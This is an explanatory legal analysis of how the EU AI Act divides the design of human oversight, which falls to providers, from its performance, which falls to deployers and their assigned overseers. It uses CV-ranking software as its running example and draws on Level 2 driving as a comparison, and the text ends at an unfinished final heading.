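# Who Designs Human Oversight and Who Performs It: AI Providers, Deployers and the Lesson of Level 2 Driving

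## Two laws that separate building a system from supervising it

Human oversight means that a person watches an automated system and can correct, overrule or stop it. That person usually did not build the system. For example, an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and one of its recruiters checks the rankings before anyone receives an invitation or a rejection. A motorist buys a car with Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed at the same time, and must watch the road and be ready to intervene at all times. The recruiter has to work with what the software company chose to show on the screen, and the driver has to work with the warnings the carmaker designed.

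Oversight design covers the decisions made before use that determine what the person supervising a system can see, understand, override or stop. Oversight performance is the monitoring and intervening that people do while the system runs. In a car, oversight design includes driver monitoring (the sensors and warnings the car uses to check that the driver is paying attention) and the choice of an operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. In hiring software, it includes whether the recruiter sees reasons or only a score, and whether rejected applicants stay visible.

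### The AI Act and its high-risk systems

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline from the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose. It bans some practices. High-risk systems, the next tier down, face the strictest requirements short of a ban, and the oversight duties apply to them.

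The European Commission's online text of *Article 6* sets out two routes by which a system becomes high-risk. The first covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU safety legislation listed in the Act's Annex I, if that legislation requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Medical devices are a typical case. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, counted eight areas in the Commission's draft of that list, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and border control. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the list now includes recruitment systems.

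Article 6 exempts systems in a listed area from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare an assessment that a person will make. A tool that converts CVs into a common format could plausibly qualify. But a system that profiles people never qualifies, and software that scores applicants on their personal data ordinarily profiles them. A provider who relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

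The AI Act's oversight duties do not directly govern a Level 2 car today, which limits how far the comparison with driving can go. EU vehicle-approval legislation sits in Section B of Annex I. For products in that section, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, leaves only the classification rule, a rule on real-world testing and some closing provisions directly applicable. The sectoral laws will adopt requirements matching the Act's "in due course". Driver assistance and the AI Act are separate regimes that happen to divide building a system from supervising it in the same way.

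### Provider, deployer and overseer

The Act assigns duties by role, and one company can hold more than one role. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the provider as the party that builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or person using the system under their own authority. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds a screening tool for its own use, under its own name, is both.

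People who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity are not deployers, so a private motorist would not be one even if the Act covered cars. There is also no organisation between the manufacturer and the driver.

The overseer, here the recruiter, is the person the deployer assigns to oversee the system. The term is shorthand for the Act's longer phrase, natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned. The Act places its oversight duties on the provider, which must enable the recruiter to oversee the system, and on the deployer, which must equip the recruiter to do so.

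The provider communicates with the deployer mainly through the instructions for use, which explain what the system can do, how to use it properly and which oversight measures to apply. These instructions, together with the provider's sales material and technical documentation, also define the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider means it for. The provider must also design oversight for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, so the deployer does not always have to deal with such use alone.

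### A law modelled on product safety

Much of this vocabulary is older than the Act. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 EU decision that set a common template for product safety laws. The template is part of the New Legislative Framework, the EU's standard approach to goods such as lifts, toys and protective equipment. The legislature writes essential requirements, the manufacturer checks its own product against them and affixes the CE mark, and the product may then be sold throughout the EU. For medicines, by contrast, a public authority examines a drug before anyone may sell it. The 2008 decision leaves the product check to manufacturers on the ground that their detailed knowledge of the design and production process makes them "best placed" to carry it out.

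A law built on that template naturally places duties on makers first. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that the vast majority of the draft's obligations fell on the provider, including the duty to build human oversight into the product, along with accuracy and cybersecurity. The template suits lifts reasonably well, because most of what makes a lift safe is in place once it is installed. It suits hiring software less well, because the software's safety depends partly on the judgement of a recruiter whom the provider does not employ and whose workload it does not know.

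The Act addressed this by adding duties for the deployer. *Recital 93*, published by Mishcon de Reya, is one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. It says that risks can come from how people use a system as well as from its design, and that deployers are best placed to understand how the system will actually be used and whom it will affect. This extends the 2008 argument from knowledge to the deployer, which supplies the people for oversight because it knows the setting, while the provider designs for oversight because it knows the system.

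*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of how the Act handles AI systems that act on their own, finds the Act more prescriptive towards providers than deployers. It notes that the deployer's duty to follow the instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. If that reading is right, a deployer whose instructions barely cover oversight may have little to do, and deployers will not reliably fill gaps that providers leave.

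Dividing duties also lets each side blame the other. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius foresaw this when discussing the ban on social scoring, the rating of citizens' trustworthiness by public bodies. Vendors would blame their customers for bad outcomes, and the customers would reply that the score had never fully determined the decision. A software company and an employer could make the same excuses after a job applicant is unfairly rejected.

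### Enacted, but not yet applicable

None of the high-risk oversight duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems under Annex III, such as hiring software, and a year later to AI embedded in regulated products under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

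The European Union's stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification written at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. European Parliament Research reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. No harmonised standard yet covers how a provider can show that people can oversee its product.

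Three other changes bear on oversight:

- A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Further copies of the same model share this exemption. A private employer could thus go on using an unchanged hiring system past December 2027 without either half of the oversight duties applying. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
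- The Commission may limit specific requirements, including the one on human oversight, for products whose own safety legislation already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to say which. Machinery has left the Act's direct high-risk regime altogether, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules.
- The general duty to train staff in AI, which already applies, became softer. Providers and deployers must take measures to support "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any level of it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the stricter competence and training duty for deployers of high-risk systems survives.

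### Supervision that nobody could have performed

Suppose the hiring software ranks a well-qualified nurse last, the recruiter approves the list, and the hospital never calls her. The file shows that a person reviewed the decision, but not whether the review could have caught the mistake. Three different sequences of events would produce the same file.

In one case, the software showed every application with the factors behind its rank, and the recruiter had the time and the power to change the order, but she approved the list without reading it. She was able to supervise the system but did it badly. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the roles people play in running AI systems, holds that a human who rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight, whereas the Act requires oversight to be effective. Such a lapse is often automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily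 on an automated system's output.

In another case, the software was just as open, but the hospital gave the recruiter eight hundred rankings a day to review, or required a director's signature before she could change one. Supervision was infeasible through organisation, because her employer's staffing and rules prevented her from supervising properly however hard she tried.

Alternatively, the software may have discarded low-scoring applications before the recruiter opened the list, and shown only a number for the rest. Even a highly skilled recruiter with plenty of time would not have found the nurse. Supervision is then infeasible by design, because the way the provider built the system prevents even a competent, trained, authorised and supported person who follows the instructions from supervising it.

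The Act does not use this phrase, but the parts of the definition come from the Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to ensure that its overseers have competence, training, authority and support, and the provider supplies the instructions. The definition assumes that the deployer has met its duties, so if oversight is still impossible, better staff would not have made it possible.

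Four points keep the label from spreading too far or too little.

Whether a person can supervise a system depends on the particular supervisory task, not on the product as a whole. A recruiter may be able to correct one odd ranking but unable to see, reviewing one case at a time, that the software marks down older applicants across thousands of files.

The provider's instructions can change whether a case counts as a design fault or an organisational one. If they call for one reviewer per fifty applications and the hospital provides one per five hundred, the fault is organisational. If they call for staffing that no employer could supply, the fault is still in the design, and the provider has only written it into the instructions. The Act lets a provider leave oversight measures to the deployer where it is appropriate for the deployer to carry them out. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in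 High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the Act into a checklist for hiring tools, has users check that such measures are "appropriate and feasible".

Whether supervision is feasible also depends on the system's purpose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She could approve every message, but then the agent would save her no work, and reviewing its work only in aggregate would miss the commitments she cares about. Supervision should count as infeasible if it requires giving up the use for which the provider sold the system. Baum and colleagues would still have such agents overseen, but would move much of the work to rules and escalation conditions that the principal sets before the agent acts.

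Bad performance is hardest to distinguish from infeasible design when the task requires sustained attention. If almost every competent person stops noticing rare errors after hours of watching a nearly faultless system, it means very little to say that they "could" have noticed one because nothing hid it. The sensible reading of "could" considers what people can do over a whole shift, not for a minute at their best, but applying it requires evidence about human behaviour. Level 2 driving supplies a good deal of that evidence. It is also a cleaner case, since a private motorist has no employer whose staffing could be to blame.

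The classification determines who is responsible because each kind of failure points to a different breach. If the software made oversight impossible, the provider has breached the requirement in the European Commission's *Article 14* to design a system that people can effectively oversee. If the staffing made oversight impossible, the deployer has failed to give its overseers the necessary support or authority. If the recruiter simply did not look, the inquiry begins with her conduct and with how her employer trained and supervised her. The deployer may also be at fault when the provider is, because a deployer must suspend use once it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed.

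Without the distinction, people tend to blame whoever was nearest. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Courts deciding on compensation can counter this with two legal concepts. One is a design defect, a flaw in a product's design, rather than its manufacture, that makes it less safe than the law requires. The other is apportionment, which divides responsibility for one injury between several parties, usually in percentages. This lets a court find both that the design was bad and that the person supervising the system was careless.

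## What the provider must design

A provider's work on human oversight starts with risk management, because the provider must know what can go wrong before it can decide what a person should watch for. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the Act's rule on risk management, describes a process that runs for as long as the system exists. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. It then estimates how serious the risks are under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, adds any risks found in data gathered after sale, and adopts measures against them.

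The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Where a risk remains, it then adds mitigation and control measures, and it gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Suppose a CV-ranking system marks down applicants with career gaps, which hurts parents and people who have been ill. The provider should first try to remove the gap from the scoring. If the pattern persists because other details in the CV reveal the gap, the provider can add an alert for when few such applicants reach the shortlist. It then tells the employer about any remaining weakness, but a warning in the manual does not excuse a provider that could have fixed the scoring.

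Oversight mostly belongs to the middle step. Article 14 directs it in particular at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider should not rely on the recruiter's oversight instead of fixing a fault it knows about.

Article 9 also requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the setting in which people will probably use the system. For example, a display that only a statistician could read would be a poor means of oversight in a personnel office. The provider must also test the system before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, to ensure that it meets all the requirements for high-risk systems. These include human oversight, so the provider must test more than the accuracy of the rankings.

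### Effective oversight, and who provides each part of it

The provider's central duty, set out in Article 14(1), is to design the system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively".

Article 14(2) also requires oversight to address the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider may sell its ranking to help recruiters decide which applications to read first, and instruct them to read every application. A busy recruiter will predictably read the top twenty and reject the rest unseen. The provider therefore has to design for that recruiter too, for instance by mixing some low-ranked applications into the first page.

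A provider is unlikely to reduce this task by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such an exclusion does not keep a system from counting as high-risk if the provider's examples and marketing promote those uses. The passage is about classification, but the Commission notes that the intended purpose also matters for assessing compliance.

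Article 14(3) divides oversight measures into those the provider builds into the system and those the deployer carries out. In a hiring system, the provider might build in a lock that holds back every rejection email until somebody has opened the application, while the employer might have a second recruiter check fifty rejected applications each week. The provider may use either type or both, in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. In each case the provider identifies the measure before sale, so the employer performs part of the oversight without having designed it.

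AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, reads the paragraph similarly in its non-binding guide to Article 14, with the provider supplying the measures and the deployer implementing them. But AESIA also lets the deployer choose how much autonomy the system has, while the provider builds the mechanisms for each level. At one level, a person approves every action beforehand, which AESIA usually recommends for high-risk uses. At another, a person can only reverse actions afterwards, which AESIA does not particularly recommend because some harm is hard to undo. Leaving this choice to the deployer fits awkwardly with Article 14(3), because a provider cannot properly identify oversight measures without deciding, or at least limiting, how far the system may act alone.

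The legislature itself specified a measure for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law may lift this rule for police, border, migration and asylum uses. For everything else, the provider has to work out the measures from a list of abilities the overseer must have.

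### The five abilities

Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists five abilities that the provider's design must give the people overseeing a high-risk system. CV-ranking software illustrates what each would require in practice. It typically extracts information from CVs, turns it into numbers it can compare, scores each applicant against the job description and produces a shortlist. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* breaks the provider's duties for this kind of system into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, which suggests how much the Act's short phrases leave open.

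The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. The provider therefore needs to measure the system's weak points and display them where the recruiter works. If the software reads two-column CVs badly, or was tested only on CVs in Italian and English, a flag on the affected applications is more useful than a sentence in an appendix. The provider could also build a page of shortlisting rates by group, with an alert when they diverge, to reveal bias that can't be seen in any single application.

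The provider must also enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias. A pop-up reminder might satisfy this requirement. The Act's wording is weak here, because a recruiter using a CV-ranking system may be fully aware of the bias and still go along with the ranking. AESIA proposes a more demanding measure, a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment so that the deployer can see whether staff catch them. The provider of a CV-ranking system could supply a practice batch that ranks an excellent nurse last. AESIA would keep the mode out of live use, where a planted error could affect a real decision.

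To interpret the output correctly, a recruiter needs more than a score. A recruiter who sees "62" needs to know whether it means a 62 per cent match, a rank or something else, and what drove it. The recruitment toolkit suggests showing which features mattered most, or a counterfactual, meaning the smallest change to the application that would have changed the result. If the software reports that an applicant would have ranked fourth with a valid nursing registration, the recruiter can check the CV and discover that the software missed the registration on page two. These explanations have to reflect how the system reached its score, which is difficult if the provider has built its product on another company's closed language model and can study only the model's inputs and outputs.

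The overseer must also be free not to use the system in a given case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. These powers require somewhat different functions. To disregard a score, the recruiter needs to see the original application without it. To override a score, she needs a control that moves the applicant up the list. To reverse a rejection, she needs the system to have kept the application and, preferably, not to have emailed the applicant yet. AESIA says the system should record what it proposed and what the person decided. An employer could then see if a recruiter had changed none of the last thousand rankings, but not whether she was right to accept them.

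Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, through a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The hard part for the provider is usually deciding what the safe state is, and it differs from product to product. An insulin pump that switches off could endanger the patient. Hiring software that stops halfway through a batch could leave some applicants rejected and others never scored, so a safe state there might be an unranked queue of complete applications with no rejections waiting to go out. AESIA adds that the deployer needs a continuity plan so that the work can go on.

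### If nobody can design effective oversight

If software disconnects part of an electricity grid within milliseconds of detecting a fault, nobody can veto the decision in time. A person can restore the power a minute later but cannot undo the harm the cut has already done.

Two qualifiers in Article 14 might help the provider of such a system. "When technically feasible" appears once, in the clause on measures the provider builds in. "As appropriate and proportionate" applies to the five abilities. Neither appears in Article 14(1), which sets the duty to make effective oversight possible.

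On a strict reading, a system that nobody can effectively oversee does not comply with the Act, however hard the provider tried. The feasibility wording excuses a provider only from building a particular measure into the product. The provider must then find a measure that the deployer can carry out, because Article 14(3) requires it to ensure oversight through at least one of these two types of measure. The proportionality wording concerns the means of implementing the main duty, so it cannot cancel that duty. Article 9 supports this reading, because the drafters wrote technical feasibility into its duty to reduce risk through design but not into Article 14(1).

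The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines describe human oversight as a "prerequisite for compliance" for high-risk systems. This favours the strict reading, but only slightly, because the Commission was explaining why human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category and was not discussing systems that humans cannot oversee.

On a lenient reading, the provider must design only as much oversight as the technology and the setting allow. Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to prevent "or minimise" risks, and under Article 14(3), the measures depend on risk, autonomy and context. Both provisions suggest that the required oversight is a matter of degree. Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and Article 9(5) accepts some residual risk. It would be strange for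 the Act to accept a risk under Article 9 and then keep the system off the market under Article 14 because of the same risk. There is also a practical argument for the lenient reading, since some systems protect people by acting faster than anyone could.

The text supports the strict reading better than the lenient one. Article 9(3) limits the risks "referred to in this Article", meaning Article 9, and Article 14 contains no matching limit. Proportionality can justify a simple override instead of an elaborate one, but it can hardly justify oversight that has no effect. The strict reading's weakness is that "effectively" is undefined. A court could hold that oversight is effective when it achieves what people can reasonably achieve with that kind of system, which would restore most of the lenient reading.

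The two readings conflict in fewer cases than the grid example suggests, because oversight need not mean intervening in real time. The European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight, and the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The same draft covers continuous monitoring, retrospective review and intervention triggered by alerts. The drafters evidently expect some systems to be too fast for live intervention. Engineers who review every disconnection and can change the thresholds would notice, over some weeks, that the grid software cuts power too readily, but they could not step in to stop a disastrous cut. Whether such oversight is effective therefore depends on which of those risks the provider has to control.

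It also matters when a measure's technical feasibility is judged. A provider that builds on a closed language model may be unable to explain its system's scores, but it chose the model. The recruitment toolkit's developers found that the Act gives such a provider a right to much less documentation from the model's maker than the authorities receive, while the provider remains responsible for the finished system. Under the Act, the two companies are meant to close the gap by written agreement. It makes more sense to judge feasibility as of the time when the provider was still choosing its components, because otherwise it could reduce its obligations by choosing opaque ones. Expense alone does not make a measure technically infeasible, although cost might affect whether the measure is proportionate.

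The question is open, because the Commission's draft guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements themselves. If a system's design makes supervision infeasible, then under the strict reading the provider breaks the law by selling it, and risks a fine, even before anyone is harmed. Under the lenient reading the sale may be lawful, and an injured person would have to look elsewhere for a remedy.

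### What the instructions for use hand over

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and sets out their minimum contents. They must describe the oversight measures, including the technical aids for interpreting outputs. They must also give the system's tested accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Where relevant, they must explain how to collect and read the system's logs.

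Useful instructions for the hospital hiring nurses would state which CV formats and languages the provider tested, how often a qualified applicant ended up in the bottom half, and when a recruiter should ignore the score. They would also state how many applications one person can properly review in a day.

Article 13 does not clearly require that last figure. It lists the computational and hardware resources the system needs, but has no corresponding item for the people. A provider could specify the memory and processors in detail without stating how many reviewers the employer needs. The duty to describe the oversight measures arguably fills the gap, since a description such as "a recruiter reviews each ranking" is incomplete without the time the review takes. Still, an explicit item would have been better, because the provider is often the only party that has tested how long a proper review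 takes.

Instructions cannot replace the interface. Article 13 separately requires the system itself to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. If the manual explains only how the score works in general, the recruiter still won't know why this nurse came last.

### Who checks the design before sale

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider checks its own compliance. The European Commission's *Article 43* distinguishes this internal check from an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to examine products. Systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and law enforcement, use the internal check. The Commission's online text of Article 43 does not yet incorporate the 2026 amendment, so details may have changed.

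Under *Annex VI*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies. It then verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The provider can complete all three steps at a desk. None expressly requires a recruiter to use the software and try to catch its mistakes, so whether this happens depends on how seriously the provider takes the testing duty in Article 9.

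The rule is stricter for providers of biometric systems, who may choose the internal check only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Where neither exists, a notified body must assess the system, whereas a hiring-software company would still assess itself. AI in regulated products such as medical devices goes through the procedure set by the legislation for that product, often with a notified body.

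The argument that the maker knows the product best is weaker for oversight than for most other requirements. A provider knows how its scoring works, but this knowledge doesn't establish whether a tired stranger can correct the scoring. The provider also has a commercial reason to conclude that the stranger can. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, and in deciding must consider how well internal checks have worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

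### What is hard to test

The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to find out whether a system meets Article 14. It reports no experiment of its own.

One way to audit human oversight is with a checklist. An auditor confirms that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This is cheap and resembles how companies already audit software. But a system can pass every item even if its overseers never catch an error. The list also has no natural end, since it could go on to specify the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

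Alternatively, researchers can observe overseers monitoring the system for a set period and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. A provider of a CV-ranking system could plant twenty wrong rankings among four hundred and require recruiters to correct at least eighteen. AESIA's forced-error mode would supply the wrong rankings. The target of eighteen would be the kind of threshold that providers must set in advance under Article 9, though the Act does not specify a number.

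Langer and colleagues identified several obstacles even to good experiments:

- Some requirements concern states of mind. It is unclear how to measure whether an overseer "remains aware" of automation bias or understands a system's limitations well enough.
- Some errors have no agreed definition. Fairness has several meanings that no system can satisfy all at once, so researchers may disagree about which rankings the recruiter should have corrected.
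- Results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Watching an autonomous vehicle demands sustained attention, while reviewing loan or job applications may call for training in ethical reasoning.
- Studies need expertise and money, which small companies often lack, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff.

They warned that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", since a provider can always justify its arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. They suggested combining the methods, with an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. That seems right for limiting cost, but a provider can tick every box, and so skip the experiment, when oversight exists only on paper. Providers would do better to run the experiment whenever a missed error could do serious harm.

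The transfer problem is especially awkward for the Act's division of labour, because a provider can test its software on recruiters hired for the purpose, in a quiet room and at a sensible pace, but cannot test it on the hospital's recruiters during their ordinary work. A good result shows that people can supervise the design under the stated conditions. That is the provider's half of the duty, provided a real employer could supply those conditions.

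### The draft standard on human oversight

A harmonised standard could settle some of this by defining "effectively" in terms a provider can measure. In December 2025 AESIA still listed oversight in a single draft with logging and transparency. By the following summer oversight had its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published the English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body BSI's page for the draft, it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it applies across sectors.

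The draft's contents list follows Article 14 fairly closely and in places goes beyond it. It has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for reaching a safe state. It also covers how quickly a person must react and what happens when overseers are overloaded, neither of which Article 14 mentions. It sets conditions for leaving measures to the deployer, and limits related to the remaining risk. It includes a clause on testing for automation bias as well as one on awareness of it. If the testing clause stays in the final standard and requires tests with real users, a provider that follows the standard will need evidence about people as well as software.

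The draft does not yet give providers a legal presumption of compliance. The standards bodies must still deal with the comments, approve a final text and publish it. The Commission must then harmonise the published standard before companies can use it to demonstrate compliance (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, 2026). On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

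## What the deployer and its overseers must do

A hospital that buys hiring software receives a finished product and instructions for using it. Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the hospital's duties as deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no changes to this article, so the 2026 amendment postponed those duties without rewriting them.

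The European Commission's text of Article 26(1) requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use the system as instructed. If the instructions require a person to open every application before a rejection goes out, the hospital has to do more than hand the recruiter the manual. It has to build that step into its routine and check that it happens.

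Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The hospital may use employees or contractors, and may review applications daily or weekly. Because the freedom is for carrying out those measures, the deployer may not drop any of them. The article does not stop it from adding its own checks.

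Some providers' instructions will contain very little about oversight, a gap that *Regulating AI Agents* identified. Article 26(2) partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to assign qualified people to oversee the system, whatever the instructions cover. But it is hard to say what qualifications those people need if the provider has given them nothing specific to do.

### Competence, training, authority and support

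The people the deployer assigns must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these four terms. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, complains that nobody says who the overseer is, and the Act indeed names no profession or job title. It leaves the choice to the deployer, although Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* indicates that the provider's oversight measures should, where appropriate, also cover the people assigned.

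Competence is what the person can already do. A person reviewing a ranking of nurses has to recognise a good nurse from an application and understand roughly what they can conclude from a score. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91*, competence includes "an adequate level of AI literacy", which is a firmer expectation than the softened general duty for staff as a whole. A hospital would fail on competence if it gave the job to a software technician who could not tell an intensive-care qualification from a first-aid certificate, even if the technician had taken the provider's course, could change any ranking and had the whole day free.

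A competent person still needs training on the particular system. A recruiter who has hired nurses for twenty years won't know that the software misreads two-column CVs unless someone tells her. In *EU AI Act defining key roles in the value chain*, the law firm Shoosmiths expects deployers to train employees well enough to "interpret and interrogate" the output, which an hour learning the controls would not achieve.

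The recruiter also needs authority, meaning her employer's permission to act on what she finds. The provider supplies the override control, but the hospital decides whether she may use it without asking. A rule that requires a director's signature for every change takes that authority away. The problem is harder to spot when she is formally allowed to change any ranking but suffers for doing so. McClune argues that systems penalise the person who overrides them, and gives no data, but the mechanism is plausible. If the hospital rates recruiters by how quickly they fill posts, and every override requires a written explanation, the recruiter who corrects the software most often will look the slowest.

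McClune also describes companies that bring back dismissed senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. These people have the competence, but a contractor on a short engagement may not have the standing to overrule a system that management has just paid for.

Support covers what the overseer needs from others while doing the job, such as time, access to the original applications, technical help and a colleague who can take over when she is ill. Recital 91 mentions competence, training and authority but not support, so the article goes further than the recital that explains it. Of the four requirements, only support clearly covers workload. A hospital would fail only the support requirement if it gave a capable, trained recruiter full power to override the system's rankings but expected her to review eight hundred of them a day.

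The Commission may provide more detail. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's list of guidelines planned for 2026, which includes one on the obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems.

### The overseer's own legal position

The recruiter personally owes no duty under the AI Act. The Act places obligations on "operators", which Osborne Clarke's text defines as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The person whom a deployer assigns to oversee a system is not among them. Article 14's list of the overseer's abilities binds the provider, though it can seem to bind the overseer. If the recruiter approves a list without reading it, she has not infringed the Act, but the hospital may have, for example if it never trained her or never gave her time to read.

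A dentist who runs her own practice and uses hiring software to find an assistant is both the deployer and the overseer, so she owes the deployer's duties.

An employed overseer can face consequences under other laws, most of them national. Her employer can discipline or dismiss her. McClune cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded chatbot answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. They were helping to train a model, so they were not overseers in the Act's sense, but their job also depended on their own judgement. A doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without looking at the scan may have to answer to the medical licensing body and, if the patient dies, possibly to a criminal court. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts that how closely a person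 followed the oversight instructions will matter if the technology causes harm.

It makes sense to put the duty on the organisation, which controls the workload and the rules. But the overseer has little to rely on if her employer does not comply. Article 26 gives her no right to refuse an assignment that nobody could perform, and no express protection if she often overrides the system. The Act allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better, so a union could negotiate a rule that overrides made in good faith never count against a recruiter's performance rating. Employers must inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, which could prompt such a negotiation. But that duty concerns workers on whom the employer will use the system, and a recruiter who only supervises it may not be one of them.

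### Monitoring and reporting

Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, pass what they learn to the provider, who could not have obtained this information about real use before sale. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Logs can show how well people oversee the system, as well as how well it works. For example, they might show that a recruiter approved each ranking within four seconds. Deployers only have to keep logs under their control, so a hospital whose provider hosts the software would be wise to secure access in the contract.

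For banks and other financial institutions, the monitoring duty counts as fulfilled if they comply with the internal governance rules of financial services law. Because the wording mentions only monitoring, a bank that has reason to think its credit-scoring system presents a risk probably still has to report the risk and suspend use, like any other deployer.

The deployer must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination against older applicants could therefore be a serious incident even if nobody was physically injured.

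### If the deployer cannot carry out the oversight

Suppose the instructions require a recruiter to read every application before the hospital rejects anyone, and after a month she has read a third of them.

The hospital could ask the provider how other customers cope, or how long the provider's testers took. Article 26 does not oblige the hospital to ask, and gives it no right to an answer beyond the instructions it should already have. Most of the information duties in that article require the deployer to inform the provider and the authorities.

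The hospital could hire two more recruiters, lengthen the hiring round or limit how many applications the software processes each day. The Act doesn't specify any of these measures, and Article 26(3) lets the hospital choose among them. In practice, though, it must do something of the kind, because it has to use the system as instructed and give its overseers the necessary support. If it can't afford any of these measures, it must stop using the software in that way, because continuing would breach Article 26(1). The article has no exception for deployers that find the prescribed oversight too expensive.

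Adding reviewers will not help if the fault lies in the design, as when software discards low-scoring applications before anyone sees them. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that duties should follow control, and that whoever can intervene in real time, typically the deployer or the person operating the system, must make sure the intervention is effective. That duty is fair for a hospital that has too few reviewers, but too demanding for one whose software leaves the recruiter nothing to correct, because controlling the workplace does not give the hospital control over the interface.

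Ideally the hospital would discover this before buying, while it can still choose another product, and a trial with its own recruiters might be enough to reveal it. The Act does not generally require a deployer to run such a trial or to decline a purchase. Its closest rule bars public authorities from using a high-risk system if they find that it is missing from the EU database, but registration shows very little about whether anyone can supervise the system.

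### Continuing to use a system that nobody can supervise

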